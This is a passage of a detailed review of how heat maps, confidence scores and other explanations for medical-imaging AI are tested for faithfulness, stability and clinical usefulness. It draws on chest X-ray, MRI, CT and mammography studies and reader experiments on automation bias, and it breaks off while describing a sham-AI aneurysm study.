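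A confidence score is meant to show how far a clinician can trust an output. The model's ordinary score is a poor guide, because a network can give a wrong answer a score of 99%. One remedy is to train several networks separately and compare their results. Five networks that score a scan between 0.89 and 0.93 agree, but if their scores range from 0.30 to 0.99, the scan is probably unlike the ones they were trained on. Another method, Monte Carlo dropout, requires less computation. It runs one network many times with different parts switched off at random. Both methods mainly detect gaps in what the model has learned. Measuring uncertainty caused by noise or ambiguity in the image itself usually requires a specially designed model.

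A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers with 80% confidence are correct. Even a calibrated score doesn't show clinicians why the model gave its answer or where in the image to look.

### Tests of faithfulness

For years, researchers judged heat maps mostly by eye. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies from 2016 to early 2021. Of the 179 that included some form of explanation, only one formally measured its quality.

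*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) described two influential early tests of heat maps, also called saliency maps. The first test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing it had learned remained. If a heat map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

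Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, failed because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomized. An edge detector, which traces outlines without any training, produced very similar pictures. Integrated gradients fell in between. The positive and negative values in its map changed almost immediately, but the shape of the bird in the test photograph remained visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the output of a randomized network for a sensible explanation.

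Later studies complicated this ranking. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. This made it much clearer where each map should point. Guided backpropagation now passed, highlighting the object that determined the answer. The paper concludes that the original test's results depend on the task and the data.

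Tests on medical images gave different results again. Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the random-weights test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). A method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient did. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues ran a sensitivity test on bone and joint images in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations of Automated AI Musculoskeletal Diagnoses* (2024).

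| Method | Adebayo: everyday images | Arun: pneumothorax | Arun: pneumonia | Venkatesh: bones and joints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Plain gradient | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Integrated gradients | mixed | fail | fail | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | pass | pass | – |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass | – |
| XRAI | – | fail | fail | pass |

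Only Grad-CAM passed throughout. A manufacturer's report that its heat maps "passed the sanity check" is therefore of little use unless it names the task, the images and the pass mark. Passing also shows only that the map depends in some way on the network's weights, and such a map can still highlight the wrong region.

In a deletion test, which is stricter, researchers remove the regions that the map ranks highest and check whether the model's score falls more than when they remove other regions. Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion, since the damage to the image may itself confuse the model and lower the score, even if the removed region didn't matter. Researchers can also try the explanation method on a simple model whose reasoning is already known, such as a decision tree, though success there may not carry over to a deep network.

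### Tests of stability

If two scans of the same patient differ only in a little noise, their explanations should be nearly the same. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) altered chest X-rays so subtly that experts correctly identified the altered images less than 44.8% of the time. Some alterations made the predictions worse without affecting the heat map. They found that popular methods had weak sensitivity, meaning the map often fails to follow a change in the prediction, and weak robustness, meaning the map can change when the prediction doesn't.

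Retraining a network can also change its heat maps. Training starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design and data end up with slightly different weights. Arun and colleagues trained such a pair on the pneumothorax images and measured how similar their heat maps were, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad scored 0.18. XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions, scored highest of the heat map methods at 0.64. Two U-Nets trained to directly outline the pneumothorax scored 0.98.

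A low score here does not prove that a heat map is unfaithful, because the two networks may rely on different features. It is still a problem for clinicians, because a radiologist who has learned how a product's heat maps usually look may have to relearn them after a software update, even if the product is just as accurate.

### Tests against expert outlines

Arun and colleagues also measured whether heat maps covered the finding. They used 1,068 chest X-rays, of which 246 showed a pneumothorax that experts had outlined. They scored each map by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. The area combines the two across all possible cut-offs for counting a pixel as highlighted, and a perfect map scores 1.

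For comparison, the researchers averaged the expert outlines from the other images into a single map and used it for every patient, regardless of what the patient's own X-ray showed. They did the same for pneumonia, using boxes instead of outlines.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to mark the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Fixed average location | 0.142 | 0.465 |
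| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

On pneumothorax, only XRAI beat the fixed location. Three methods, including Grad-CAM, showed no statistically significant difference from it, and four did worse. But XRAI failed the random-weights test on both sets of images, so its maps were the most plausible in the study but among the least faithful.

A heat map can have poor overlap and still be faithful to the network. If the network recognised a pneumothorax by the chest drain, a faithful map would highlight the drain and get a lower overlap score as a result. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this, and recommend using a detection or segmentation network if the aim is to show where the finding lies. That advice has held up well for radiologists who need to know where to look.

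Saporta and colleagues extended the comparison in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They tested seven methods on ten conditions, according to Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind human experts on findings that were small or had complex shapes, as expected from its coarse grid. Grad-CAM did better when the model was more confident, so its maps are probably least accurate on the doubtful cases where a clinician most wants help.

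More recent results vary widely. Many come from the pointing game, which counts how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the expert's outline. On mammograms, Aktas and colleagues report scores of only 0.41 for Grad-CAM and 0.30 and 0.35 for two related methods. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 images. Its average intersection over union was also good, at 0.72. This measure divides the area that the map and the outline share by the total area they cover, so a map that contains the whole lesion but is twice its size scores 0.5. Most of the few lesions that the maps missed were smaller than 3 millimetres or had low contrast.

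Heat maps can therefore locate some findings well, but a good result for lung tumours does not carry over to mammograms, let alone to thin bleeds. Results also depend on which cases the researchers include. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, all for images that the model had classified correctly. They found that 95% matched the expected region at least partly, while 9% showed visible attention to artefacts. Clinicians also need to know how the maps look when the model is wrong, since a convincing map could then do harm.

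### A framework from FDA scientists

*Evaluating Explainability* (2026), which presents the views of FDA scientists and not agency policy, arranges these tests in a sequence. The scientists would first test consistency (whether similar images get similar explanations), then plausibility, then fidelity, their word for faithfulness. An explanation that passes all three goes on to a test of usefulness with clinicians. This order saves money because the first three tests can use existing images, while the last needs medical experts. A scorecard would record the results, the method's intended users and its known failures.

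The scientists tried the first three steps on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because a computer generated the images, they knew exactly where each lesion was and could vary the X-ray dose without exposing any patient. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Eigen-CAM highlights the dominant pattern in the feature maps, regardless of the network's answer. Ablation-CAM switches off parts of the network to measure how much each contributes to the answer.

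Changing the dose or rotating the image noticeably altered the heat maps from both Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM, while the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM matched the lesions much better and also did better on fidelity. Blanking out the regions it highlighted lowered the model's accuracy, but blanking out those highlighted by Eigen-CAM did not, so the model probably did not need the regions that Eigen-CAM marked.

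The framework leaves pass marks to each application. A regulator or hospital could require the scorecard today, but would still have to decide how much inconsistency to accept. Because plausibility is tested before fidelity, a heat map that correctly reveals a model's reliance on a chest drain would fail the first test and might never reach the second. That order makes sense for choosing an overlay for radiologists, but a developer looking for faults would want to keep the map. The framework does call for separate evaluation of plausibility and fidelity, with the example of a map that exposes a flawed classifier by highlighting patient information in the background.

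### Tying generated text to the image

Harrison.Rad 1.5 is a vision-language model that drafts reports on X-rays and mammograms. It is not cleared for clinical use. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes, as exploratory work, an "explainability engine" that uses values the model already computes while answering.

The engine can produce a heat map for a whole answer or for a single word, so a reader can ask which region led to "effusion" and which to "left". Mall and colleagues tested the maps on two public image collections where experts had drawn boxes around the findings. They counted a hit when the highlighted region fell within the box.

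| | Answers correct | Heat map hits |
|---|---|---|
| Bone X-rays with fractures | 90.2% | 78.7% |
| Chest X-rays | 61.2% | 90.2% |

They take the chest result as evidence that the model's answers are grounded in the image, since it usually highlights the right place even when it answers wrongly. But if 90.2% of the maps highlighted the right place and 38.8% of the answers were wrong, then at least 29% of cases had a well-placed heat map with a wrong answer. On the bone X-rays, at least 11.5% of cases had a correct answer with a misplaced map. A radiologist who used the map to decide whether to believe the answer would often accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. The hit rates would also be more informative if compared with a simple baseline, such as Arun and colleagues' average location, because findings on chest X-rays can be large and tend to appear in similar places.

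The second part of the engine deals with concepts. For each of 41 findings, Mall and colleagues compared the model's internal values for images with and without the finding, and took the average difference as a direction. These directions separated new images with a finding from those without it fairly well, averaging 0.873 for chest findings and 0.895 for bones and joints on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

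That shows that the model contains the information, but not that it uses it. To test whether it does, they added or subtracted the direction while the model processed images without the finding, a technique known as steering. If the model uses the direction for "fracture", adding it should make the word "fracture" more likely and subtracting it should make the word less likely. This happened for 19 of the 41 findings, including fractures, dislocations and fluid in the lungs.

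Subtracting the direction lowered the word's score for every finding, so Mall and colleagues consider all the directions dependable for suppressing a finding. But for 21 of the findings, adding the direction at either strength also lowered the score. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the score fell by 4.4 when they subtracted the direction and by 7.4 when they added it. A large push in any direction might simply disrupt the model, and testing pushes in random directions would help to rule this out.

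The engine also reports a confidence score, calculated from how spread out the model's internal attention is, how much its components disagree and how steadily its internal values change from layer to layer. Mall and colleagues noticed that some uninformative words or symbols receive disproportionate attention, which makes the model seem more certain than it is. The engine corrects for this, but the correction was small in their examples, typically lowering the score from 0.81 to 0.79.

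The confidence score is not calibrated and varied little in the examples, with ordinary cases at about 0.80 and the historic first X-ray of a hand at 0.76. When Mall and colleagues showed the model a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple inside, it reported a breast prosthesis with high confidence and kept to that answer when challenged. The heat map was centred on the apple. The model had based its answer on the right object but misidentified it, so neither the map nor the score would have alerted a reader to the error.

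These experiments test whether regions and concepts influence the model's words, but they don't establish whether the reasons the model writes down are its real ones. If a report says that a shadow at the base of the lung suggests pneumonia, researchers could remove the shadow from the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the sentence is not a faithful explanation of the diagnosis, even though it may be good radiology.

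### Uncertainty in mammography

Confidence scores can be more immediately useful in triage because they can determine who reads an image. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch team's test of this on more than 40,000 past screening examinations. When the AI was confident, it alone decided whether to recall a woman, and two radiologists read the rest. This would have cut the radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* adds that simple measures of uncertainty worked at least as well as complex ones, and that all the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

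The best measure was the entropy of the model's average probability of cancer, which is highest when the probability is near 50% and lowest near 0% or 100%. It can't catch errors the model makes with high confidence. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a 52-year-old woman with an early cancer in the milk ducts, whose scan one radiologist considered normal and another suspicious. The AI gave her a low score, classed its prediction as certain and would not have recalled her.

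Another group showed radiologists its system's uncertainty ratings. The system sorts results into reliable positives, reliable negatives and an uncertain zone, where it advises radiologists to rely on their own judgement. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?*, reports results presented in December at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America. Average sensitivity was 95% with the system (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, was 94.6% with the system, 71.1% with standard AI and 66.4% without AI.

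These are large gains, but the figures can't come from an ordinary screening population. If 6 in 1,000 women had cancer, readers with a sensitivity of 61.7% and an assumed specificity of 90% would have a negative predictive value of about 99.7%. The reported value was 66.4%, so the test set must have contained far more cancers than usual, and readers may behave differently when cancers are that common. Specificity, positive predictive value and overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The researchers call for larger studies in more varied populations.

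### What only clinicians can test

Most tests of heat maps scored the maps themselves, whereas the mammography experiment measured people's decisions. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* also measured decisions, by having three radiologists read the scans first without heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, though seeing each scan a second time may also have helped. The FDA scientists would test usefulness in a similar way, by comparing how well or how fast clinicians do the same task with and without the explanation.

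Technical scores are a poor guide to how much an explanation helps a clinician, because the benefit depends on what the clinician already knows and how long the explanation takes to read. *Evaluating Explainability* cites an experiment in which people took 140% longer with a detailed graph of the model's evidence than with an ordinary heat map. A triage product that used such a graph could pass every technical test and still delay a decision about a stroke. A crude patch that leads a radiologist to a bleed they had missed could also help more than a perfect outline around one they had already seen.

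## How image complexity limits an explanation

A wrist X-ray and its heat map fit side by side on one screen, so a clinician can compare them at a glance. A head CT has dozens of slices or more, and an MRI also includes several kinds of image of the same organ. Either scan may show any of many possible findings, and the right reading can depend on an earlier scan or the patient's symptoms.

### Many slices

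An MRI scanner takes several sets of images, or sequences, with different settings so that different tissues stand out. Suppose a brain examination has four sequences of 30 slices, and the software puts a heat map on every slice:

4 × 30 = 120 heat maps

120 × 2 seconds = 240 seconds, or 4 minutes

The radiologist spends those four minutes on top of the time needed to read the scan. A patient with a suspected stroke would lose about 17 days of healthy life to the delay, based on the estimate in the ContaCT summary.

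A single marked key slice takes two seconds to view. A careful radiologist would also check the same level in the other three sequences, and two slices above and below it in all four. That makes 20 images and 40 seconds, a sixth of the time for the full set. The key slice doesn't show any second lesion elsewhere in the brain, which is a particular problem for a specialist acting on a phone preview. The time saving is only a calculation so far, because experiments comparing a key slice with a full stack of heat maps are hard to find.

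The software also has to choose the right slice. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) studied a breast MRI model in which one network processes each slice and another combines them, giving each slice an attention weight. These weights are an imperfect guide to what drives the result, so the slice with the highest weight may not be the right choice. In a deletion test, maps built from attention weights did better than chance but worse than Grad-CAM. A manufacturer could check a key slice by removing it and seeing whether the flag disappears.

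Other researchers build the explanation in three dimensions. *3D ReX* (2025) covers parts of a brain MRI to find the region responsible for a stroke classification. The region it found depended on what filled the covered parts. Blank values and tissue from a healthy brain led to different regions, and average values gave no interpretable result. A radiologist who saw only one of these maps would not know that another reasonable setting gave a different region. *COGENT* (Rząsa, Zabdyr and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactual versions of lung CT scans by changing a three-dimensional model of the scan. Medical experts commented on the results, but comments can't establish whether the method improves decisions.

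### Several images of the same organ

Doctors don't give every MRI sequence equal attention. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2022) quotes a neurosurgeon who said that about 90% of the time spent reading a scan for glioma, a type of brain tumour, goes on T1C, the sequence taken after an injection of contrast dye. The doctor gave one heat map 75 out of 100 because it outlined the tumour well on another sequence, FLAIR, but didn't give priority to T1C.

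A single overlay doesn't show which MRI sequence mattered. Grad-CAM can't show this for the usual kind of network, because the network mixes the sequences in its first layer and Grad-CAM works from a late layer. It produces one map, which the software can only copy onto all four sequences.

Jin and colleagues measured the importance of each sequence with its Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP. The value is the average gain in accuracy from adding that sequence to every possible combination of the others. Take an invented model with two sequences that is 50% accurate with neither, 85% with T1C alone, 70% with FLAIR alone and 90% with both:

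T1C: ½ × [(85 − 50) + (90 − 70)] = 27.5 points

FLAIR: ½ × [(70 − 50) + (90 − 85)] = 12.5 points

The two values add up to the full gain of 40 points. A clinician can conclude from them that the model relies mostly on T1C on average across many patients, but not whether it does so for the scan on the screen.

To test individual heat maps, the researchers generated artificial tumours whose shape on T1C always gave the right answer and whose shape on FLAIR did so only 70% of the time. They confirmed that their model relied on T1C alone, so a perfect heat map would put all its colour inside the tumour on T1C and score 1. The best of 16 methods scored 0.49, and Grad-CAM scored 0.02. On real scans, the maps for right and wrong predictions scored too similarly for a doctor to use them to spot an error. Some methods were also too slow for urgent triage. Occlusion took more than 16 minutes per scan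 on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for Grad-CAM.

Mammography has a simpler version of the problem. Each breast normally appears in two views, and overlapping normal tissue can look like a lump in one view and disappear in the other. Separate overlays on the two views don't show whether their marks refer to the same spot. Matching the marks in pairs would show this, and the radiologist could check each match.

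### Tests with neurosurgeons and radiologists

The most informative experiment on multi-sequence scans also concerns glioma. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training, to read 25 brain MRIs and decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. The neurosurgeons answered first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heat map for all four sequences, which they could play as a video.

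| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and heat map | 88.5% |
| AI alone | 88.0% |

The prediction improved the neurosurgeons' answers, but the further gain from the heat map was small enough to be due to chance. After seeing the prediction, they changed 44 of 759 answers, 36 of them for the better. After seeing the heat map, they changed 13, 9 for the better and 4 for the worse.

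Interviews suggested that this was because the maps showed where the model had found something but not what it had found. One neurosurgeon wondered whether a coloured patch stood for dead tissue in the middle of the tumour, then rejected the idea because a larger area of dead tissue had no colour. Others couldn't tell why the maps highlighted areas outside the tumour.

The experiment may underestimate the value of heat maps, since participants had already answered twice before they saw one and may have been reluctant to change their minds. They also had at most about a minute and a half per scan, because the survey took 30 to 40 minutes. The original scans had 155 slices in each of four sequences, and viewing all 620 heat maps for two seconds each would take more than 20 minutes. Jin and colleagues had chosen SmoothGrad as the most faithful of the 16 methods, but in the 2022 comparison it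 scored only 0.03 on the artificial tumours, though it did fairly well when the researchers removed the regions it ranked highest. A more faithful map might have done better, but it would still not have identified what the neurosurgeons were looking at.

Studies of prostate MRI suggest the same. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews three of them. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar methods poorly, mainly because the maps marked the wrong place. Its companion study, also with ten radiologists, found no improvement in detecting lesions. The third gave seven radiologists interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, and reported better understanding, trust and accuracy in scoring lesions. The groups were small and the designs differed, so the contrast is only suggestive. According to *Clinical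 readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, an interactive explainable model for prostate MRI shortened non-experts' reading time by 58 seconds. An explanation therefore doesn't have to slow the reading of a complex scan, although the AI's prediction may account for some of the time saved.

Larger experiments often do not test the explanation itself. *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* included 61 readers from 17 countries, but it compared AI help with no AI help, so it could not isolate the effect of any explanation.

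Evidence is thinnest for CT, the scan used in many of the triage examples so far. Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Twenty used X-rays, 12 used MRI and only 4 used CT. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviews 371 studies, and CT was the most common type of scan, used in 139 of them. The two reviews cover different diseases, but researchers seem to build explanations for CT far more often than they test them with clinicians.

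### Many possible findings

A flag labelled only "abnormal head CT" could refer to a bleed, an infarct, a tumour or a fracture. Grad-CAM and similar methods compute a separate heatmap for each possible finding, so software that checks 30 slices for 20 findings could produce 600 heatmaps.

Merging the maps into one overlay saves time but can lose much of the information. The breast MRI model that Poolpol and colleagues studied chose among three answers: no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. In the deletion test, where a lower score is better, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 when it explained one answer. A version averaged over all three scored 0.475, close to the 0.512 for removing regions at random. Some other methods lost almost nothing from averaging, so a manufacturer that merges maps needs to test its own method.

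The alternative is to name each flagged finding and mark it separately, for example "bleed, left side, slice 14". This also addresses the neurosurgeons' complaint that colour alone doesn't show what the model found. Marking only the most obvious finding would waste a strength of overlays. A neurosurgeon in the glioma study said that one large tumour tends to hold a doctor's attention, and that the heat maps were good at picking up smaller ones nearby.

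### Information outside the image

A small spot on a lung scan is worrying if it is new, and much less so if it looked the same two years ago. A heat map on today's scan would highlight the spot in both cases. The radiologist needs to see the earlier scan beside today's, with the change marked or measured.

Some models already compare scans from different dates. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes LILAC, which passes the images through identical networks to locate and measure changes. Earlier scans are often missing or taken at irregular intervals, so an explanation should state which scan the software used for comparison, or that there was none.

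If a model combines a head CT with the patient's symptoms, age and medication, an overlay can show only how the image affected the score. If the model flags a scan mostly because the patient takes blood thinners, the heat map might highlight normal brain tissue. The software would need to list the other information beside the image and show how much each item changed the score.

If the model receives only the image, the clinician has to supply any other information about the patient. A doctor who knows that the patient fell on the left side can weigh a faint mark there differently from the same mark elsewhere. Experiments rarely give clinicians such details. The neurosurgeons in the glioma study had no information about the patients beyond the MRI, although in practice surgeons also consider symptoms when they decide whether to operate.

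### When there is nothing to point at

Marks work best for findings with a definite location, such as a bleed or free air that has leaked from the bowel into the abdomen. If software flags free air, an arrow directs the radiologist to a dark crescent, and the radiologist can judge whether it is air.

Other judgements depend on the whole image. To estimate a child's bone age, a radiologist compares the shape and maturity of many bones in the hand with reference images. A heat map may correctly colour the growth plates, where the bones lengthen, but it could look the same whether the model's answer was 10 years or 12. Reference images for both ages would be more useful, because the radiologist could see which fits better. A finding of "abnormal brain" can also depend on the whole image if the abnormality is general shrinkage rather than a lump.

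Heat maps are also harder to interpret when the scan is normal. In Poolpol and colleagues' comparison, the answer-specific methods all highlighted the lesion on a breast MRI with a malignant lesion, but their maps varied much more on a scan without one. Grad-CAM and one other method produced noticeably different maps despite similar overall faithfulness scores. A radiologist would see only one of these maps and could easily read too much into it.

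According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), Nicolson and colleagues tested explanations for a judgement based on the whole image. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and then with explanations based on typical examples. The explanations raised the clinicians' confidence without significantly changing how much they trusted or relied on the model, and some clinicians did worse with them. The study was too small to rule out that a better set of examples would help, but raising confidence without improving estimates is a poor result for a safety feature.

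### Features people cannot see

A doctor can easily miss a small second tumour but can see it once the software marks it. Explanation is hardest when the doctor cannot see a feature even after the software marks it.

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT and 0.81 on mammograms. The patients' own answers confirmed that the models were usually right, but nobody could see how the models made their predictions.

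The researchers then looked for the source of the signal. Body-mass index alone scored only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached no more than 0.65. The models still worked on chest X-rays filtered so heavily that no anatomy was recognisable. In most cases, they performed almost as well on one-ninth of the image as on the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that saliency maps had highlighted, scores fell but stayed at 0.67 or above.

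Because the signal is spread so widely, a heat map could highlight almost any part of the chest and be partly right, but a radiologist looking there would see ordinary lung or bone.

*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found a weaker effect in ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex well but race less accurately, and the race predictions did not generalize well to other hospitals. The models seemed to infer race from other characteristics that are more common in some groups. The signal in X-rays may also be a mixture of ordinary traits, although the ones Gichoya and colleagues tested could not account for it. Either way, a clinician can't check the signal by eye.

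Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly labelled Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Their own experiments show that information about race is available to such models, but they do not show that diagnostic models use it. If a triage model did use it, the heat map might still highlight the lungs and look sensible. A hospital is more likely to discover the problem by comparing the rate of missed findings between groups.

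Some models use a mammogram on which radiologists see no cancer to estimate a woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the coming years. Part of that estimate may come from dense tissue, which radiologists can see and the software could report in words. The rest may come from patterns that nobody can name. If an overlay highlights a patch of normal-looking tissue, the radiologist will find nothing there whether the warning is right or wrong. Even a biopsy might not show which it is, because the cancer may not exist yet.

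There is little evidence on how clinicians respond to explanations of such risk scores. A score's track record is probably the most useful thing to show them, for example how many of 1,000 women with the same score developed cancer within five years. A screening programme could use that figure to decide who should have an MRI or an earlier appointment.

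## Reader experiments with annotations and heat maps

The neurosurgeons who read glioma scans gained almost nothing from heat maps once they had seen the AI's prediction. Researchers studying head CTs, mammograms and chest X-rays have found larger effects, some helpful and some harmful. In most of these experiments, the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong, which strongly affects the result.

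Researchers also have to choose how to measure reliance. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a method in which people answer, see the AI's advice and then answer again. Suppose a radiologist at first overlooks ten bleeds that the software flags, then changes six of those answers after seeing the advice. The score for relying on the AI is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. If the same radiologist correctly clears five scans that the software wrongly flags, and sticks to four of those answers, the score for self-reliance is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Ideally, both scores would be 1. Cases where the first answer already matches the advice count towards neither score, because researchers can't tell whether the radiologist relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

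Many experiments measure only whether the clinician's final answer matches the AI's advice, so their counts of over-reliance and under-reliance include mistakes that clinicians would have made without the AI.

### Annotated head CTs

One experiment comes close to the case of the disputed head CT. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes its design and main results, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from the version later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Participants from ten countries, 50 radiologists and 75 novices (medical trainees and doctors from other specialties), looked for bleeding on 50 head CTs, each with information about the patient. Everyone read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with only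 the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI's advice was right in 80% of cases.

When the annotated advice was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 84% higher than without AI (95% confidence interval 49% to 128%). A reader who is right on 80% of scans unaided would then be right on about 88%. The participants also became more confident.

The 84% includes the benefit of the prediction and leaves out the cases where the AI was wrong, so it overstates what the annotations achieved. Better evidence for the annotations is that they reduced under-reliance. Clinicians can't reject advice they haven't received, so this comparison must be with predictions shown without annotations. The annotations helped most on difficult scans that did contain a bleed, which makes sense because a thin film of blood is easy to overlook but often recognisable once someone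 points to it.

Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. Under-reliance was associated with high uncertainty, so participants seem to have rejected good advice mostly when they were unsure. But the result is also partly due to the researchers' decision to make 80% of the advice correct. Over 50 scans, a participant received correct advice about 40 times and wrong advice about ten times. A participant who rejected one in ten pieces of correct advice would lose four correct answers. To lose as many through over-reliance, the participant would have to follow four of the ten pieces of wrong advice. Under-reliance can therefore do more harm in total even if clinicians are much more likely to follow a given piece of wrong advice than to reject a given piece of correct advice.

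### Heat maps when the AI is wrong

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, focused on wrong advice from AI. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them with cancer, in three phases at least a month apart: alone, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps. The AI graded each mammogram on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to record how suspicious a finding is. The researchers moved 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists, so that these grades were wrong but still believable.

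For half of these altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's grade before making their own decision. For the other half, they read the mammogram first and could then revise their answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the share of altered cases in which they went along with the wrong grade:

| | AI alone | AI with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
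| Grade shown first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Grade shown after a first reading | 33.9% | 17.2% |

The heat maps roughly halved the errors, which is surprising given how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of a mammogram. The effect was smaller but still clear after statistical adjustment. When the AI came first, the odds of following a wrong grade fell by 44%, compared with about 62% based on the raw counts.

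The improvement has two other possible causes. The heat maps came in the last phase, when the radiologists had already read the same mammograms twice and had more experience of the AI's mistakes. A month's gap makes individual images harder to remember, but the radiologists would still remember that the AI is unreliable.

The other reason is that the researchers produced the errors themselves, whereas Grad-CAM computes its map from the network, which had not made these mistakes. Unless the researchers also altered the maps, a radiologist could have seen a strongly coloured lump next to a grade that was too low and noticed the mismatch. When a network makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same calculation and is more likely to match it.

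Some of the remaining errors probably had nothing to do with the AI. When the radiologists read alone, they were wrong on 13.8% of the mammograms with unaltered grades, which is not far below the 17% or 18% with heat maps, although the two figures may count errors differently. The radiologists did not avoid bad advice simply by ignoring the AI, since their accuracy on the mammograms with unaltered grades rose from 86.2% unaided to 90.1% with AI and heat maps.

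Wrong grades had already misled radiologists in an earlier mammography experiment, which RSNA (2023) announced. Accuracy dropped sharply at every level of expertise.

Another experiment tested what happens when the software overlooks a cancer. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the 60 mammograms included 14 cases in which the AI missed a cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reader's sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists' eyes stopped on these images less often and for less time with AI, which may explain the drop.

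*Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract on the same problem, recommends that manufacturers account for it when setting the software's cut-off.

### A placebo for aneurysm software

An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst and cause a bleed. In *Development and Validation of a Sham-AI Model for Intracranial Aneurysm Detection*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a sham model on the same 16,422 CT angiograms as a standard model, but designed it to find almost no aneurysms while raising about as many false alarms as the standard model. The sham model acts as a placebo by giving radiologists suggestions that look real, so researchers can separate the effect of receiving a suggestion from the effect of the suggestion being right.

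Twenty-eight radiologists read scans of 300 patients, 50 of whom had an aneurysm. In the first round, half the scans came with suggestions from the standard model and half with those from the sham model. After a break, the radiologists read the scans again with the models swapped.

| | Standard model | Sham model |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm patients detected by the software alone | 96.0% | 0.0% |
| Other patients correctly left alone | 82.0% | 76.0% |

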